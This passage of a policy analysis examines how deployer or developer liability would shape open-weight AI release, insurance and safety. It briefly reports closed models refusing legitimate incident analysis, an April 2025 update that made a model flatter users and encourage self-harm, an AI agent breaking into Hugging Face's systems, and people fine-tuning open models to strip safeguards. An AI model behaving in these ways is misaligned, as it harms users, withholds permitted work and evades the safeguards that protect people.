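DuPont's experience suggests, though, that developers may not feel protected by a rule that makes deployers liable if the deployers cannot pay. The law already put most of the responsibility on Vitek, but patients sued DuPont anyway because Vitek was bankrupt. A developer could likewise face ten years of litigation when a deployer runs out of money. Compulsory insurance for deployers would reduce this risk, and so would a quick way for courts to dismiss claims against developers that had only published a sound model.

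A sudden loss of supply is also less likely with open-weight models than it was with implant materials. When DuPont left the market, implant makers had to find another plastic. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, clinics would still have their copies of Qwen, so the harm would build up gradually as the old model fell behind newer ones.

Leaving the market also protects a developer less than it protected DuPont. A supplier that stops selling plastic avoids liability for new implants, but a developer that stops releasing models may still owe damages for new uses of its old ones. The threat of liability therefore has the most influence before the first release, because withdrawing later only avoids liability for models the developer has not yet released.

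A company that gains as much from openness as Alibaba's cloud business does might accept considerable legal risk. DuPont had no reason to do so for jaw implants. A university laboratory earns less from a release and has less money for lawyers, so it might stop releasing models sooner, even though fewer people would bother to sue it.

Foreign developers may hardly respond if American courts cannot reach them. The evidence from implants is mixed. Foreign implant makers could still get materials from foreign suppliers, but Congress found that foreign suppliers were refusing to sell materials for certain devices made in the United States. These suppliers presumably feared that selling to an American manufacturer would bring them into an American court. Posting weights online requires no sale to an American, so a Chinese developer without American assets has less to fear. American rules on developer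 liability would probably reduce the number of American open-weight models more than the total number available.

### What developers have said and done

AI companies have said that legal risk affects whether they release models, although their best-known statements are about liability for catastrophes rather than for accidents that injure one person. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of very large models over catastrophic harm caused by those models or some modified versions of them. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers liable for what other people did with their models, but it was lobbying against the bill and had good reason to predict the worst. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so we don't know whether Meta would have stopped releasing open models.

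Companies' actions are more informative. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 then withheld the rights to its multimodal versions from people and companies based in the EU, though they could still use products that others had built with those versions. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea altogether.

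These are the closest parallels to DuPont's letter, because the companies kept releasing the models but excluded the places where they saw the most legal risk. Meta seems to have been concerned mainly with whether European privacy law let it train on users' posts, not with liability for injuries. The restrictions are also much weaker than DuPont's refusal to sell, because they deter a bank or a hospital with a legal department but do not stop anyone from copying the files.

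In late 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its open-weight model Gemma had generated a false sexual misconduct allegation about her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model, and said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions. The weights remained available to download. Google could quickly reduce its legal risk from the copy it hosted, but it had no control over the copies on other people's computers.

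Companies also have reasons for withholding weights that have little to do with liability. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once released. It released the model the following month. Meta turned away from open releases in 2026 and returned to them a few months later, without any new AI liability law from Congress.

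## Would use concentrate in large firms or move to other models?

If deployers are liable, larger firms would probably build a greater share of the products that use open-weight models, because testing, record-keeping and insurance cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Experience in hazardous industries suggests that the opposite can also happen, if large firms hand risky work to small ones that cannot pay damages. A big shift to closed models looks less likely for now, because open-weight models are much cheaper and the standard indemnities from closed-model companies cover copyright and similar claims, not claims by injured patients.

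### Fixed costs and small deployers

Suppose a triage assistant saves $4 a message after expected damages and the cost of staff checks. Testing the model, keeping records good enough to use as evidence in court and paying for legal advice cost $120,000 a year, regardless of the number of messages. A hospital group with 300,000 messages a year would gain $1.08 million a year from the assistant. A practice with 10,000 messages would lose $80,000, so it would choose not to use the assistant.

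The practice can avoid most of this cost by buying the assistant from a software firm that does the testing once for all its customers. If 50 practices share the $120,000, each pays $2,400, and a practice with 10,000 messages has a net gain of $37,600. Liability could therefore reduce the number of clinics that build their own systems while leaving the number that use open-weight models almost unchanged. But some of the testing can't be shared, because a model that works well on one clinic's patients may do worse on another's.

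CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on American medical AI, cites estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if its product needs FDA clearance. It also reports that 96% of large American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 59% of small ones. The gap was wider between hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) and independent ones (37%).

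Those gaps don't measure the effect of liability, because large hospitals also have more data and more technical staff, and predictive AI includes tools much older than language models. CPI plausibly argues that unclear liability rules favour large companies because they can afford the lawyers, but it doesn't estimate the effect separately. Miller and Tucker's finding that small hospitals reacted most to the electronic discovery rules is better evidence.

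### Websites and their suppliers after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some idea of which suppliers firms keep when their legal risk rises. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors handle personal data.

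*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) reports scans of more than 27,000 popular websites, made as if by a visitor from France, once just before the deadline and 13 times in the following six months. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors on a site fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of their squared market shares, rose 17%.

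Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among all other vendors, concentration fell by about 6%. Websites apparently favoured the two best-known vendors rather than large vendors in general.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their concentration had returned to their levels before the law, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6% higher. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small. Vendor use had also been growing before the law, which makes the later figures hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law also affected how foreign sites treated European visitors. But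 three quarters of the initial drop came within days of the deadline, which is hard to explain by anything other than the law.

The websites in the study correspond to deployers, and the vendors to the companies that supply them. The study suggests that a clinic worried about lawsuits would drop a little-known host or fine-tuning company before it dropped Microsoft or Amazon, but it does not show that large websites gained at the expense of small ones. Switching to a large supplier need not reduce the use of open-weight models, since the large cloud companies host them too. The shift to large suppliers might also last longer than it did for websites, because an injured patient can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

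### When risky work moves to small firms

A hospital group that fears liability might hire a start-up to sort its messages instead of sorting them itself. If the start-up has few assets, it has little to lose from an accident, and the hospital group may escape most of the cost. The number of small deployers would then rise, and use would look less concentrated.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied work that exposes people to substances that can cause disease many years later. By the time workers fall ill and sue, a small firm may have closed. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave large companies a reason to spin off such work. They link those changes to the entry of small corporations into risky industries. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational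 Choice*, quotes Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate that the incentive to evade liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20%.

That is a very large effect to infer from the number of new firms. A count of firms does not show whether small firms took over dangerous tasks from large ones, and risky industries may have attracted small firms for other reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of American state laws on hazardous waste, concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier production under strict liability but that their number did not necessarily grow.

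The triage case also lacks the long delay before anyone sues, because the patient knows within days that something went wrong. The comparison fits better for a model that screens job or loan applicants, since unfair decisions might go unnoticed for years, and a start-up that made them could have closed by then.

### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limits on liability and confirmed that states could set their own. According to Brooks, 20 of the 23 coastal states put no limit on what a company might owe. Shipowners and journalists predicted that big oil companies would stop carrying their own oil and leave it to small operators with old ships and no money.

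The big companies, by contrast, carried more oil. Brooks obtained shipping records for roughly the 20 largest oil companies. Their share of the crude oil moved by water within the United States was about 28% throughout the 1980s, then jumped to 62% in 1990 and reached 67% by 1992. The amount they carried more than doubled in one year, from 52 million to 110 million tons. In Britain, where the law had not changed, major oil companies carried 12% more in 1990, but the amount fell back the next year.

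The jump is suspiciously fast, because Congress did not pass the Act until August 1990 and the companies' share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1993. The companies could have reacted to the spill itself by chartering ships they did not own, but a change in how the records identified a ship's operator could also have produced some of the jump. Their share of the fleet rose from 30% in 1990 to 42% in 1996, which supports the direction of the finding but not its size.

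Brooks explains the result with a numerical example. A job is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident. Careful work costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while careless work costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. An accident causes damages of 1,000, which a large company can pay in full, but a small contractor has only 500.

The large company would do the job carefully and expect a profit of 79. The contractor would do it carelessly, but because it could pay only about half the damages, the two firms together would make 86. Hiring the contractor therefore gains them 7 at the expense of whoever is injured. The gain shrinks if a court might make the large company pay what the contractor cannot.

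| Chance that the large company must pay the rest | Gain from hiring the contractor, if damages are 1,000 | Gain from hiring the contractor, if damages are 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 17 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 60% | 1 | −1 |
| 80% | −1 | −7 |

In the example, higher damages discourage contracting out only when the company's chance of having to pay is above 50%. When the chance is 20%, doubling the damages raises the gain from hiring the contractor from 5 to 11. The example therefore does not support Brooks's conclusion that higher damages reduce contracting out whenever there is any chance of the company having to pay. The oil companies had good reason to think they could not escape the consequences of a spill, since some states, including Florida, made the owner of the oil liable if the shipowner did not pay, and an oil company's reputation would suffer whoever owned the ship.

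A hospital may be in a different position, because the EU's new product liability rules make a clinic strictly liable for an assistant it builds for itself but not for one it buys. If the seller is a start-up with no money, the clinic can legally shift the risk to a firm that cannot pay for it. American patients can sue the hospital for carelessness, perhaps in choosing such a supplier, but they have to prove it. Requiring software firms to carry insurance would make this strategy less attractive. The oil law had a similar rule, which raised the funds a tanker operator had to show from $150 to $1,200 per registered ton.

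The oil companies also protected themselves while keeping control of their shipping. Many moved their American ships into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names, and Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. A hospital group could likewise put its AI service into a separate subsidiary. If AI use were counted by parent company, this would appear as concentration in a large firm, even though patients might have only the subsidiary's assets to claim against.

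### What an indemnity is worth

Deployer liability does not by itself favour closed models. A clinic that expects the same number of injuries with an open-weight model as with a closed one will owe the same damages. Liability gives it a reason to switch to the closed model only if that model is safer or its supplier will share the cost.

The supplier would have to offer a lot to make up for the price difference. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average. At that ratio, a deployer that would pay $240,000 a year for a closed model could run an open-weight one for $40,000 and save $200,000. Suppose the expected harm is $300,000 a year with either model, and the deployer would have to pay for all of it.

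| Share of the harm that the closed-model supplier covers | Value of the indemnity | Saving from open weights | Deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | Open-weight |
| One third | $100,000 | $200,000 | Open-weight |
| 80% | $240,000 | $200,000 | Closed |

The deployer switches once the indemnity covers more than two thirds of the harm. If the supplier halved its price to $120,000, the saving from open weights would fall to $80,000, and the deployer would switch if the indemnity covered a third of the harm.

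But an indemnity for 80% of the harm would cost the supplier $240,000 a year, which is everything the deployer pays it. If the supplier raised its price to recover that money, the deployer would go back to the open-weight model. An indemnity moves the loss from one company to another without making it smaller. It can justify a switch if the supplier can prevent some of the injuries, or if a small deployer will pay extra to avoid a loss that could ruin it. It is worth less to a deployer that could not have paid the damages.

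### What suppliers promise now

The published indemnities of closed-model companies are much narrower than the ones in this example. In its *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to protect business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists six exclusions, including cases where the customer disabled safety features, modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Software that feeds a model's answers into a clinic's appointment system might well count as a combination.

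Anthropic's commercial terms, in the version that ConductAtlas quotes, also protect customers only against intellectual property claims, including claims about the model's training data. The protection applies only to paid use that follows the terms. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, IBM and Adobe among the companies that had already introduced similar protection by the end of 2023.

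None of this would help a clinic whose AI assistant missed a heart attack. Another clause that ConductAtlas quotes requires customers to defend Anthropic against claims arising from uses that break its usage policy. That policy has required a qualified professional to review some kinds of medical advice, so a clinic that had dropped its nurse's check could have to pay Anthropic's legal bills as well as its own.

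If claims about intellectual property make up a tenth of the deployer's expected $300,000, the standard indemnity is worth at most $30,000, and the deployer keeps the open-weight model. An advertising agency might choose differently, because copyright is probably its main legal risk and physical injury is a minor one. Liability may therefore push publishers and agencies towards closed models well before it moves clinics or robot makers. A very large customer may also be able to negotiate better terms than the published ones, which would be another advantage of size.

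A deployer can also keep using open-weight models and pay a host to run them. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves. The deployer then has a contract with a company it can sue, but the contract may not cover the claims the deployer faces. In one contract filed with American securities regulators, the cloud company CoreWeave agrees to cover claims over security incidents, and claims that CoreWeave or its service infringed intellectual property or privacy rights. Those terms would help a clinic after a data breach, but not after a model gave a wrong answer. CoreWeave mainly rents out computing power, so companies that sell access to particular models may promise something different.

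Some open-weight developers offer protection themselves. IBM publishes its Granite models for anyone to download and also sells access to them through its watsonx.ai platform, where it offers an intellectual property indemnity. Someone who downloads Granite without a contract gets only the usual disclaimer. A developer that can sell such a service can therefore keep deployers worried about liability without closing its models.

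### Developers that cannot be sued

Liability could also lead deployers to switch open-weight models. An American clinic that had paid an injured patient could more easily try to recover some of the money from an American developer than from a Chinese one.

The AI LEAD Act would make this difference very large, because the clinic would owe damages for an unmodified model only if the model's developer could not be sued or could not pay. If all of the $300,000 in expected harm came from defects in the model, choosing an American model over a Chinese one would save the clinic up to $300,000 a year, which is more than it would save by choosing open weights over a closed model. The clinic would accept a somewhat less capable model for that saving, and the best American open-weight model is only about three months behind the best Chinese one.

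Liability for developers alone would instead push deployers toward Chinese models. Deployers would have no legal reason to avoid those models, and they might have fewer American ones to choose from.

### Insurance

A deployer that gets no indemnity from its supplier can try to buy insurance, but ordinary policies may no longer cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of adding standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, which writes policy forms that many insurers use, drafted three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as libel when they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI.

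The triage patient's claim would probably fall under the clinic's malpractice insurance, usually a separate policy that Verisk's forms do not change. The software firm is more exposed because it may rely on general and professional liability policies that now exclude its main product.

Other insurers see a new market. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The insurance can pay damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

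An insurance exclusion for all generative AI makes open-weight and closed models equally hard to insure, so it discourages the use of both. Policies that depend on testing could favour either kind. An insurer can learn more about a closed model that thousands of the insurer's customers use in the same form, but an open-weight model stays the same after the test. With either kind of model, a small deployer will probably pay more for each dollar of cover, because an insurer needs about as much time to assess a small system as a large one.

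When Congress created a new liability in 1980 by making companies pay to clean up hazardous waste, insurers at first saw an opportunity. By 1983, at least a dozen were selling pollution cover, according to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, an article published by the Cato Institute. By the end of 1984, only about eight were left worldwide. Most of these insured petrol stations and dry cleaners, and just two covered chemical plants and similar risks. If AI insurance followed the same pattern, a firm that uses AI to draft routine letters might still find cover when a clinic could not, regardless of their size.

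The mutual associations that insure most tankers also threatened to abandon American routes after the Oil Pollution Act. They stayed, and in 1991 they added a surcharge of 32 cents per registered ton for each voyage. Brooks points out that the United States was the world's largest market for shipping oil and would have been very costly to leave. AI may soon be too large a part of the economy for insurers to avoid, but they are more likely to cover uses with a record of past claims, and few fine-tuned models have one.

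### Prices and market shares

Nagle and Yue took their prices from OpenRouter, a service that lets companies send requests to many different models through one connection. In 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue there. Many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or about 70% of what they spent.

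The total is a rough guess, because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and standard tests leave out much of what customers care about. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands or reluctance to use foreign models might explain the pattern, but could not separate these causes. Fear of liability might have contributed, and if so, it was already keeping some customers from using open-weight models before any new liability rule.

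Market shares have since changed a great deal. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. But if closed models were still six times as expensive, they would have taken almost three quarters of the spending on those tokens. OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily, and Tunguz notes that open models are still only a fraction of all AI use.

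Chinese models' share has grown too, from 4.5% of business customers' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 to at least 30% in every week from early February 2026, with a peak of 46%, according to a CNBC investigation that Park summarised for the news site Forkast. Some are much cheaper than American models. In an extreme case, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash while OpenAI charged $5.00 for GPT-5.5, though V4 Flash is a smaller model and not a close substitute for every task. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) attributes the low prices to competition among hosts, which can all offer the same weights and so push prices down towards the cost of computing.

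No major change in liability law explains this growth, so legal risk was probably not the main obstacle for OpenRouter's customers. They have had little reason to worry, because courts have decided few cases about AI injuries. The figures mainly show how strongly deployers respond to price when they expect to pay little for accidents. A hospital that expected to pay in full for accidents might choose differently, and its requests may never pass through OpenRouter.

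### How experience slows switching

Deployers also stay with a model because they have learned how to use it. Xu and colleagues analyze this over two periods. In the first, a deployer adapts one developer's model to its product. In the second, a rival developer appears, and the deployer can stay or switch.

Let *Q*₁ be the use that the deployer's product gets in the first period, which depends on how much work the deployer puts into it. Each unit of use teaches the deployer something about the model, and *k* measures how much this reduces the later cost of adapting models from the same family. The developer's openness, *η*₁, measures how much its published weights, documents and tools help deployers to adapt the model. If the deployer stays, its experience divides its adaptation costs by 1 + *kQ*₁. If it switches, the experience is useless, but some of the published material also works with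 the rival's model and divides the costs by 1 + *η*₁. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if

*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁.

The deployer's profit rises in proportion to the same factors. Suppose that it would earn $1 million with neither advantage, that *kQ*₁ is 0.3 and that *η*₁ is 0.2. It earns $1.3 million if it stays and $1.2 million if it switches. Xu and colleagues do not consider liability, but to make switching worthwhile in this example, the rival would have to offer an indemnity worth more than $100,000. The deployer in the earlier example saves $200,000 a year with open weights. If it also lost $100,000 a year by switching, even an indemnity for the full $300,000 would only let it break even.

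Under this condition, an open developer also makes it easier for its customers to leave. With these numbers, the developer can raise *η*₁ to 0.3 before it loses the deployer. If the rival offers an indemnity worth $100,000, the limit falls to 0.2, assuming that the deployer's experience stays the same. The developer could respond by publishing less, cutting its hosting fees to encourage more use or offering an indemnity of its own. Deployer liability could give a developer such as Alibaba a reason to be less open even though it would owe no damages. The developer could also decide that this customer was not worth keeping. Xu and colleagues find that it would then do best to stay fully open and charge a high fee while it can.

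A liability rule will more easily get a deployer to switch models if it takes effect before the deployer has learned much about one of them. But liability may make experience easier to transfer. A clinic that builds a set of 1,000 difficult patient messages to prove that it tested Qwen properly can use the same messages to test any other model. In an extension of their model, Xu and colleagues show that a developer finds it harder to keep a deployer whose experience carries over.

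How much experience carries over seems to depend on the work. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that companies increasingly send easy tasks to cheaper models automatically, and that software for doing this is becoming a standard feature of business platforms. Firms that work this way could respond to a new indemnity or liability rule almost at once. The model host Fireworks, by contrast, told Constellation Research that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models customers have specialised on their own data. The triage assistant runs on such a model, so its software firm would have to fine-tune and test a replacement before the clinic could safely switch.

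## What deployer liability would do to safety

Deployer liability would probably reduce accidents in the ordinary use of open-weight models, provided that deployers can pay for them. It would do less to stop firms from carelessly weakening a model's safeguards, and very little to stop people from using a model to commit crimes. The effect also depends on what deployers switch to. A clinic that switches to a closed model gets a supplier that can correct a mistake for every customer at once, but a hospital that hands the work to a start-up with no money may leave nobody with a financial reason to prevent mistakes.

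Nobody seems to have compared injuries from open-weight models under different liability rules. The argument therefore rests on surveys of existing safeguards, a few incidents and three theoretical models, only one of which is mainly about open weights.

### Errors, carelessness and deliberate misuse

Liability works best when the injured person can find a deployer that has money and could have prevented the harm. That is more likely for some kinds of harm than for others.

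| | Error in ordinary use | Careless modification or set-up | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A triage assistant misses a heart attack | Fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards | A fraudster runs a modified model at home |
| Who is the liable deployer? | The clinic or the software firm | The firm that changed or installed the model | The fraudster |
| Can the victim find it? | Usually | Often, unless someone changed the model anonymously | Seldom |
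| Can it pay? | Often, through insurance | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Can it prevent the harm? | Often, with checks and testing | Yes, if it notices the problem | Yes, but it intends the harm |

Deployer liability is best suited to errors in ordinary use. When a clinic's triage assistant wrongly marks a message as routine, the patient knows which clinic he wrote to, the clinic probably has insurance, and it could have had a nurse read the messages marked routine. If the original model has a weakness that the clinic cannot repair, the clinic can still choose another model or keep certain messages away from the assistant.

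Careless modification is harder to prevent because the firm responsible may not notice it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss when fine-tuning accidentally weakens safeguards. The health-software firm would test whether its fine-tuned model still sorted messages correctly, but it might not test whether the model still responded safely to a patient who mentioned suicide. Strict liability would give the firm a reason to look for such failures, while a negligence rule would give it less reason if courts accepted the standard tests as reasonable care.

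It can also be hard to find out who made the mistake. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries. Researchers can sometimes trace a model's origin by comparing weights, but this works less well for versions that combine several models. Watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression. Under deployer liability, the patient doesn't have to trace the mistake, though a firm that pays him may still need to do so to recover its money.

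When misuse is deliberate, the deployer is a criminal who already risks prison and probably worries little about damages. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The users of such models may need little skill. Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops the GLM family of open-weight models, explain in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, others can download and run it.

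Some misuse involves a legitimate deployer. If a fraudster tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing a customer's details, the customer can sue the bank, which could have limited the chatbot's access. For liability, this case is closer to a careless set-up than to a criminal running a model at home.

### The safeguards that developers build in

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI described testing what its model could do after someone deliberately tampered with it, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Developers may do more than they report, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes worst-case testing of open-weight models as uncommon.

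Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to be one of the most durable safeguards, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had patched after training. The method appears to work better for whole scientific fields than for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests. Users can also still give the model the missing information. Other methods try to make safeguards harder to remove, but enough fine-tuning can undo any of them.

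Deployers have little reason to demand models that resist misuse. A clinic, for example, does not plan to build a weapon, so it has no use for that resistance. A clinic that is liable for its accidents will pay for ways to prevent them, such as a second program that screens questions and answers. But a criminal who runs the model can switch that program off. Deployer liability could therefore make clinics much safer while leaving the weights as easy to misuse as before.

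### Who does the safety work

Even for ordinary errors, deployer liability could reduce safety if it led developers to do less safety work and deployers did not make up the difference. Two theoretical papers differ on whether this would happen.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the computer scientist Nikita Tsoy considers a provider that sells access to a model to several competing firms. The firms bear all the costs of accidents. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then bargain with it over access fees, add their own safety training and compete for customers.

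Suppose a firm's accident costs are *D*/*s*, where *s* is the total safety work done by the firm and the model's provider, so doubling the work halves the costs. If each unit of work costs the firm *c*, the firm wants a total of √(*D*/*c*) units. With *D* at 10,000 and *c* at 1, that total is 100. If the provider has already done the equivalent of 40 units, the firm adds 60, and if the provider has done nothing, the firm does all 100. Quadrupling the damages for each accident raises the total to 200 and halves the number of accidents.

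Competition gives the firms another reason to invest in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that firms therefore do more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profits. They may still do too little to protect the people they could injure, since those profits leave out any harm the firms do not pay for. More competitors can also reduce each firm's spending on safety, because each firm has less profit to protect. The provider may invest too little as well, because its safety training helps every customer but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

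Tsoy also briefly considers open-weight models, assuming that their developers do only basic safety training. In the example, each deployer would then do about 100 units itself. That is as safe as using a provider that had done 40 units, but less safe than using one that had done 150.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards instead of accident costs. A developer builds a model with a certain level of safety, and a specialist, such as the health-software firm, can raise that level. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two share in proportions they agree on beforehand.

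The table shows a simple case in which the parties split the revenue equally. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Safety standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
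| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.30 and specialist 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In this example, a standard of 0.40 for the specialist makes the product less safe than having no standard. Without a standard, a developer that did nothing would share the revenue from a product with a safety level of only 0.25, because the specialist would choose to add no more than that. With the standard, the developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.40. Standards between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, lower ones have no effect, and higher ones increase safety. Setting standards for both parties can make the product safer and increase both parties' profits, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

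Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, each customer has a target for total safety, so it does any safety work the provider leaves out. The provider bargains over its fee after doing its own safety work, and the more it has left for customers to do, the less it can charge. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer's share of revenue is already fixed, so the developer loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise.

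Strict liability for deployers resembles the accident costs in Tsoy's model. Negligence is closer to a minimum standard, because a deployer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts expected only a little care from deployers and none from developers, the result could resemble the 0.40 standard in the table.

Both models assume that the deployer pays the developer, which may not be true when weights are free. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a developer that receives no revenue does no safety work with or without a standard, so a weak standard cannot reduce it. A weak standard is more likely to backfire when a developer earns money from its users, as Alibaba does from hosting, or when the clinic pays the software firm. Neither model explains the safety work that developers do for other reasons, such as protecting their reputations.

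### How changes in use affect safety

Suppose clinics sort 10 million messages a year. As in the earlier example, there are six serious injuries per 100,000 messages when staff sort them, ten when an assistant without safeguards does, and two when an assistant with safeguards does.

| How clinics sort the messages | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 1,000 |
| Staff only | 600 |
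| Assistant with safeguards | 200 |
| 80% with safeguards, 20% through judgment-proof firms without them | 360 |
| 50% with safeguards, 50% through judgment-proof firms without them | 600 |

If liability led solvent clinics to add safeguards but moved half the messages to judgment-proof firms, there would be as many injuries as if everyone stopped using AI. That would be fewer than before if nobody had been using safeguards, but more than before if most clinics had already adopted them to protect their reputations.

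One advantage of moving to closed models is that the provider can monitor use and correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use a model with a flaw that injures a total of one patient a day across all the clinics. A closed provider that fixes the flaw after ten days limits the harm to ten injuries. If an open-weight developer publishes a fix just as quickly, but half the clinics take another 90 days to install it, 55 patients will be injured. Deployer liability could reduce this difference, because a clinic that ignored a published fix would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

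The disadvantage of closed models is that many deployers depend on a few suppliers. A bad update can affect all 1,000 clinics on the same day, while clinics that run their own copies of an open-weight model can test an update first. A popular open-weight model also spreads its flaws to many products, but its users do not all have to change versions at once.

A closed provider can also refuse a legitimate request in an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff tried to use closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the staff finished the work on their own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. OpenAI later said the main cause was one of its internal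 research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The case is a good reason to keep an open-weight model available for emergencies, but one incident doesn't show how often closed models refuse such work.

When deployers move to hosts, some of the advantages of both closed and open models remain. A host can keep records, check who its customers are and block suspicious requests, while a deployer can still take the weights to another host. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that such checks have to shift to hosting platforms and deployers, because the developer no longer controls access. Hosts matter most for the largest models. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so most small firms and many criminals would need a host.

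Deployer liability would not necessarily make hosts do all these checks. A liable clinic wants records that could help it defend a lawsuit, and may pay a host to keep them. It has no similar reason to pay the host to investigate other customers, who might use the same model for fraud. Lawmakers would probably have to require those checks or make hosts liable for failing to do them. Even then, a criminal with enough equipment could download the weights and run the model without a host, and smaller models need much less equipment.

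### When withholding weights delays attackers

None of these changes in use would stop criminals from running a published model. Liability could limit deliberate misuse if it led a developer to withhold the weights. A developer is more likely to withhold them if it is liable itself, or if it expects to be sued because deployers cannot pay.

In Commey's analysis, sophisticated attackers, such as foreign governments and organised criminals, may steal a withheld model, build their own or use a competitor's. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain software, can also look for substitutes. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). Releasing the model helps a group most when it would otherwise still have no substitute.

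| Assumption | Attackers with no substitute after one year | Defenders with no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers take 1.05 years on average, defenders 1.43 | 39% | 50% |
| Attackers take 5 years on average, defenders 8 months | 82% | 22% |

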